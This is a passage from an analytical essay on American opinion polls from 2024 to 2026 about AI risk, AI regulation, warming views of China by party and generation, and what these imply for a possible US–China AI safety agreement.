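Three organisations asked questions that allow some comparison over time, and answers to the most direct question about China hardly changed. The Ronald Reagan Institute asked in June 2025 and again in its 2026 survey how concerned people were about China developing AI more advanced than America's. The share who were extremely or somewhat concerned fell from 78 to 75 percent, and the share who were extremely concerned fell from 48 to 45 percent. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

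The institute's 82 percent figure for May 2024 isn't comparable with the figures from its other two surveys, although the three together would look like a steady decline. In 2024 the institute asked about "Chinese development of artificial intelligence capabilities" without mentioning an American lead, and people can worry about Chinese AI even if they expect it to remain behind.

Opinion of AI itself changed much more. In the Chicago Council's surveys, the share who thought AI's benefits were not worth its social and political risks rose from 27 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in July 2026. That increase is far larger than the sampling error in a typical national survey, and the September warnings cannot have caused it because they came later. In the 2026 survey, 51 percent of respondents called AI a critical threat to vital American interests in the next ten years.

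Part of the rise may come from people forming an opinion for the first time. On a related question about regulation, the share who said they did not know enough to answer fell from 37 to 16 percent in a year. Americans in all political groups became more likely to say there was too little regulation of technologies such as AI. By 2026, 60 percent of Democrats, 51 percent of independents and 45 percent of Republicans said so. El Baz and Bach think the likely reason for the shift is that more people use AI and more industries have adopted it.

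Each party is divided on regulation. Seventy percent of liberal Democrats thought there was too little, compared with 54 percent of Republicans who do not support Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, 43 percent of moderate and conservative Democrats, and 40 percent of MAGA Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a sharper difference between the parties in September, when 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

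Over a shorter period, from March to September, Quinnipiac's results barely changed despite the breaches and warnings in between. In September, 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34 percent thought it would do more good. But the question was about daily life, and people could become more afraid of a catastrophe without expecting AI to do them more harm day to day.

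Change Research asked different questions in its two surveys on rules, so they don't provide a clean fourth comparison. In March 2025 a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive globally. The April 2026 question was about rules that might mean losing the lead to China. Swartz reports that majorities in every party group favored stricter rules in 2025, but for 2026 says only that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. If Republican support did fall, the mention of China could account for the entire drop.

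In 2018, 49 percent of respondents favoured cooperating with China, but none of the 2026 polls repeated the question. These polls can therefore show that Americans became more worried about AI, but not whether support for cooperation rose or fell.

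## Warmer views of China, and divisions by party and age

If Americans have become more willing to work with China on AI, it may be because they fear AI more or because they view China less negatively. Pollsters have asked about China far more often than about AI cooperation, and opinion of China has warmed considerably since 2024. The reason matters because goodwill towards China could disappear in a crisis over Taiwan, while people who want an agreement because they fear AI would still want one.

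### The thaw since 2024

Since 2006, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, the research institute that ran the July survey on AI's risks, has asked Americans whether the US should pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively work to limit the growth of its power. A majority chose cooperation in 2019. Smeltz and Kafura's *American Views of China Plummet; Public Split on Containment or Cooperation* found opinion divided in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

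The Chicago Council on Global Affairs also asks people to rate their feelings towards China from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The average fell from 32 in 2022 to 26 in 2024, the lowest since the Council began asking in 1978, according to its *American Views of China Hit All-Time Low*. By then, most people wanted to limit China's power. The Council's *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* describes the change that followed in 2025, and Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, gives the July 2026 results.

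| | 2024 | 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average warmth towards China | 26 | 35 | 39 |
| Prefer friendly cooperation and engagement | 40% | 53% | 57% |
| Prefer limiting China's power | 55% | 44% | 40% |

(The Council's 2025 report gives the 2024 average as 24, which would make the rise slightly larger.)

The Council surveyed more than 2,000 people in both 2024 and 2025, so sampling error cannot explain the 13-point rise in support for cooperation. The further four-point rise in 2026 is only slightly larger than sampling error could produce.

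An average of 39 is still colder than neutral. *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (Clancy, 2026) reports the same pattern in a Pew survey that September, in which 1,168 adults rated China more warmly than respondents had in 2021 but still coldly overall.

The cooperation question also doesn't show how many people want both policies. In 2024 the Council offered a third option, to cooperate when appropriate and limit China's growth when appropriate, and 55 percent chose it, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Many people who moved from "limit" to "cooperate" may therefore have wanted both all along and changed only which they considered more urgent.

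### Party and age

In the first year of the change, support for cooperation rose most among Democrats, from 47 percent in 2024 to 66 percent in 2025. Independents' support rose from 44 to 56 percent. Republicans' support went from 28 to 33 percent, which could be chance. The resulting 33-point gap between the parties was the largest since the Council first asked the question.

Republicans moved more in the second year. In July 2026, 63 percent of MAGA Republicans still wanted to limit China's power, but 57 percent of other Republicans preferred cooperation. MAGA supporters made up 61 percent of the party, so about 44 percent of all Republicans must have favoured cooperation, about 11 points more than in 2025. Among Democrats, 72 percent of liberals and 64 percent of moderates and conservatives favoured cooperation.

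Republicans' average warmth toward China rose from 20 to 31 in two years, while Democrats' rose from 29 to 45. The Star's *Rise in Republicans wary of China as bipartisan agreement lessens* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting in January that Republicans increasingly opposed friendly cooperation. But that article covers a Council study of fifty years of surveys, and Republicans can be much more hostile to China than they were decades ago and still less hostile than in 2024.

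Age became a dividing line very quickly. Jin and Kafura, in *Gen Z Isn’t Concerned About China*, give each generation's support for cooperation in the 2024 and 2025 surveys:

| Generation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation Z (born from 1997) | 38% | 59% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 42% | 58% |
| Generation X (1965–1980) | 40% | 48% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 38% | 48% |

In 2024 the generations barely differed in their support for cooperation with China. Support rose in all of them over the next year, but about twice as much in the two younger ones. The generations differ more on whether China is a threat. In 2025, 62 percent of baby boomers saw China's rise as a critical threat, compared with 34 percent of Generation Z.

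Age divides Republicans too, so young people's preference for Democrats does not fully explain the difference between age groups. Responsible Statecraft's *China hawks are losing the public opinion battle* cites a survey by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, in which 45 percent of Republicans under 50 saw China as a power to cooperate with and 24 percent as an adversary. Among Republicans over 65, the figures were 18 and 67 percent. Responsible Statecraft argues against confronting China, but the Manhattan Institute has no obvious reason to exaggerate young Republicans' friendliness toward China.

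### How much Americans mind a stronger China

In the numerical example at the start, a respondent who thought a Chinese lead would be disastrous needed far more confidence in Chinese compliance before accepting an agreement. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) analyses a late-2025 YouGov survey that asked 1,500 adults about a Chinese lead in power generally, rather than in AI. Forty-seven percent thought China had already overtaken the United States in power and influence or would within five years, and 63 percent thought it had the advantage in technology. Yet 62 percent said their own lives would not get worse if China became the more powerful country, and only 14 percent expected their lives to get much worse.

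Fifty-two percent of people aged 65 and over expected their lives to get worse, compared with 27 percent of those under 30. A narrow majority of Republicans also expected this, while a large majority of Democrats did not.

Chivvis and colleagues infer that the public would be unwilling to give up much to stay ahead of China, which goes a little beyond their evidence. Three quarters of the respondents said American power was important to them, and people sometimes make sacrifices for things that don't affect their daily lives. The survey was part of a Carnegie project that looks for ways to reduce international conflict, and the inference suits that aim. Respondents were also more likely to be imagining a larger Chinese economy or navy than a Chinese superintelligence, and being wrong about superintelligence would be much worse.

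Third Way, a centre-left think tank that advises Democrats, polled 1,000 registered voters in the first week of May 2026. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026) reports that 69 percent wanted the government to work with China where the two countries' interests align, "rather than trying to stop China at every turn". Few people would choose to stop a rival at every turn, so the wording probably raised the figure. Sagatelova and Guha say the share has more than doubled in three years, but the earlier figure is for people who said "something similar", so a change of wording could account for part of the increase.

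Third Way studied how Democrats could win voters' trust on China and advised them to be tough about jobs and unfair trade. Sagatelova and Guha do not discuss AI, but they found that voters' two leading worries about the relationship were cyberattacks and economic dependence. People in focus groups talked about attacks on power grids, banks and traffic lights. Someone who fears such attacks might support the official AI talks, or might want to keep China from getting advanced AI at all.

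### What caused the thaw

Generational change is the easiest explanation to test, because deaths and eighteenth birthdays replace only one or two percent of adults each year. In 2025 Generation Z was 11 points more favourable to cooperation than the baby boomers, so replacing 2 percent of adults would have raised national support by about 0.2 points (0.02 × 11). Support rose by 13 points that year, and it rose within every generation. People must therefore have changed their minds, and the shift was larger among the young.

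Jin and Kafura suggest that social media and familiarity with Chinese culture have made young Americans less hostile to China. This fits the fall in the share of Generation Z who feared China, from 50 percent in 2020 to 34 percent in 2025. It fits the cooperation question less well, since in 2024 Generation Z was no more supportive of cooperation than its grandparents' generation. It is also too early to know whether these voters will stay friendly as they age. Baby boomers' views were volatile, with the share who saw China as a critical threat rising from 42 percent in early 2020 to 70 percent in 2023.

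The cost of tariffs fits the timing of the first year much better. Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods steeply in the spring of 2025, and the Council's survey followed in July. In *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms*, Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues (2026) report that 76 percent of Americans think the tariffs on China have been bad for the cost of living. If prices were the cause, views should have warmed mainly towards trade with China. They did, but the change began before the new tariffs. Support for cutting trade with China even at a cost to consumers fell from 57 percent in 2021 to 45 percent in 2024, and then to 34 percent in 2025. High inflation after the pandemic is a likely reason for the first part of that fall.

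The share of Democrats who wanted to forbid American companies to sell sensitive high-tech products to China also fell, from 78 to 56 percent in a single year, while the Republican share stayed at about 83 percent. Prices cannot easily explain the drop among Democrats, because a ban on such sales does not affect the price of groceries. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs suggests that Democrats accepted competition with China under Biden but disliked it under Trump.

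Responsible Statecraft disputes the idea that the thaw will end with Trump's presidency. It argues that if Democrats were simply opposing Trump, they would have turned against cooperation when he took it up. Democratic support was at least 64 percent in July 2026, about the same as a year earlier, despite Trump's meetings with Xi in Busan and Beijing. The argument is good but not conclusive, because many Democrats may still have associated Trump with tariffs and seen cooperation as the alternative to his policy.

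If Republicans were following Trump, they should have warmed to China after he did, and his most loyal supporters should have changed the most. The Republican increase came in the right year. Most MAGA Republicans still want to limit China's power, which Kafura presents as a sign that Trump's base has not embraced his approach, but a group can change a great deal and still be the most hostile. Assuming MAGA supporters were also 61 percent of Republicans in 2025, their support for cooperation could have roughly doubled since then, from about 18 to 35 percent, while other Republicans' views stayed the same. The party totals would be identical if MAGA views had not changed and support among other Republicans had risen from about 30 to 57 percent. Only the first case would show Trump's supporters following him.

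Tariffs and party loyalty are also hard to separate, because partisans disagree about what tariffs do. According to Smeltz and colleagues, 62 percent of Republicans say that tariffs in general have been bad for the cost of living, but 71 percent of MAGA Republicans think they have been good for the economy. A Democrat who blames tariffs for her grocery bill may be reacting to the bill, to Trump, or both.

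Fear of AI is a weak explanation for the overall warming in Americans' views of China. The share of Americans who thought AI's benefits were not worth its risks rose by 12 points between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, but most of the increase in support for cooperating with China had happened by July 2025. Americans also changed their views on subjects that have little to do with AI. For example, the share who favoured using American troops if China invaded Taiwan fell from 52 percent in 2021 to 38 percent in 2026.

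If fear of AI were the main reason people support cooperation, the groups that worry most about AI should also be the most supportive. The July 2026 survey allows a rough comparison, using El Baz and Bach's figures for the share of people who think the government regulates AI too little.

| Group | Too little AI regulation | Prefer cooperation with China |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 70% | 72% |
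| Moderate and conservative Democrats | 43% | 64% |
| Republicans outside MAGA | 54% | 57% |
| MAGA Republicans | 40% | At most 37% |

Liberal Democrats rank first and MAGA Republicans last in both columns, as either party loyalty or fear of AI would predict. But Republicans outside MAGA were more likely than moderate and conservative Democrats to want stricter AI rules and less likely to want cooperation with China, which fits party loyalty better than fear of AI. Four groups are too few to show which explanation is right, and wanting more regulation is not the same as fearing a catastrophe. Because the Council asked the same people about AI and China, researchers could compare those who call AI a critical threat with those who do not, within the same party and age group. If the first group were no more supportive of cooperation, fear of AI would be an unlikely cause of that support.

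### Engagement without trust

A thaw with other causes could still make people more willing to cooperate on AI, but people can warm to China without warming to Chinese technology. Concern about China overtaking America in AI hardly changed between the Reagan Institute's 2025 and 2026 surveys, and the institute concluded that both parties see the Chinese threat with "remarkable clarity". The institute promotes American strength abroad, and its two surveys do not cover the first and larger part of the thaw. Still, other evidence suggests that people distinguish between China and its technology.

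In a March 2026 poll of 1,025 adults by NPR, the Chicago Council and Ipsos, 62 percent opposed significantly reducing trade with China, while seven in ten wanted to forbid sales of sensitive high-tech products to it (Montanaro 2026, *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs*). At least 32 percent (62 + 70 − 100) must have held both views.

American Compass, a conservative think tank, found something similar about AI chips in a YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters in early May 2026, shortly before the Beijing summit. Fifty-eight percent wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China, 33 percent would sell only older chips, and 9 percent would sell the most advanced. Yet 66 percent wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi that would increase economic cooperation, and only 12 percent wanted him to take a hard line that would separate the two economies further. At least 24 percent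 of respondents (58 + 66 − 100) therefore wanted both the ban and closer economic ties.

American Compass campaigns for such a ban, so readers should treat the size of the majority for it with some caution. Respondents read an argument for each side and could choose a compromise, which is fairer than most sponsors' questions. But they also read that the United States was "far ahead" in chips, which may have made a ban look like a way to protect that lead. The result on economic cooperation is more persuasive, because American Compass wants the two economies to separate.

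The group also asked people who opposed some or all chip sales to choose the best argument for restrictions. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44 percent chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, and 17 percent chose the argument about building the biggest possible lead in a race. About a quarter of all respondents thus saw the danger of AI as the best reason to keep it from China, so rising fear of AI does not necessarily increase support for an agreement.

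Young people were less restrictive here as well. Thirty-nine percent of Generation Z wanted a complete chip ban, compared with 69 percent of baby boomers, though the Generation Z figure comes from only 122 people. Democrats and Generation Z were also more likely to say that AI is not a race, because everyone benefits from technological progress, than to call winning the race very important. A voter who gives that answer isn't necessarily worried about safety, and might welcome Chinese AI and see no need for either country to slow down.

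In the Jin and Kafura analysis, Generation Z was divided on sales of sensitive technology to China, with 49 percent in favour of forbidding them and 46 percent opposed, while about 80 percent of baby boomers and Generation X wanted to forbid them. If Generation Z keeps these views, a future president may find it easier to offer China chips in exchange for a safety agreement, a trade that almost all supporters of such an agreement in Washington now oppose.

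Americans can have a good reason to accept economic ties with China while doubting an agreement on AI. A farmer who sells soybeans to a Chinese buyer learns within weeks whether the buyer has paid, and can stop selling if he hasn't. An American government that agreed to a mutual slowdown might not learn for months that China was secretly training a larger model, and by then it might have lost its lead for good. Seventy percent of American Compass's respondents thought the Chinese Communist Party controls both private companies and the military, so that helping one can help the other. A Chinese company's promise to follow safety rules would do little to reassure someone who believes this.

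*Survey of American Public Opinion on China* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, 2026), the newest survey on the subject, separates feelings about China's people from feelings about its government. The Chicago Council and the Brookings Institution commissioned it to inform the incoming Congress. Ipsos surveyed 1,022 people from its randomly recruited panel between September 25 and October 5, 2026, just after Xi's visit to Washington. Brookings has long taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts on AI, so it has some stake in public support for dialogue.

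EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* reports that members of both parties liked the Chinese people, disliked the Chinese government and Communist Party, and considered it very important to avoid a war. Eighty-eight percent of respondents said technology and innovation contribute to China's global influence, more than said so of its economy or its military. The article mentions no question about AI. The full results are in Brookings' *How do Americans see China?* (2026).

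Democrats strongly disliked the Chinese government but wanted to cooperate with it where possible, and most thought it very important to work together on shared problems such as climate change and arms control. Republicans wanted the United States to stay stronger than China and were uncomfortable with the idea of the two countries being equal. A Democrat who sees China as a technological equal may therefore regard a mutual AI slowdown as a fair bargain, while a Republican is more likely to ask whether America would still be ahead when it ended.
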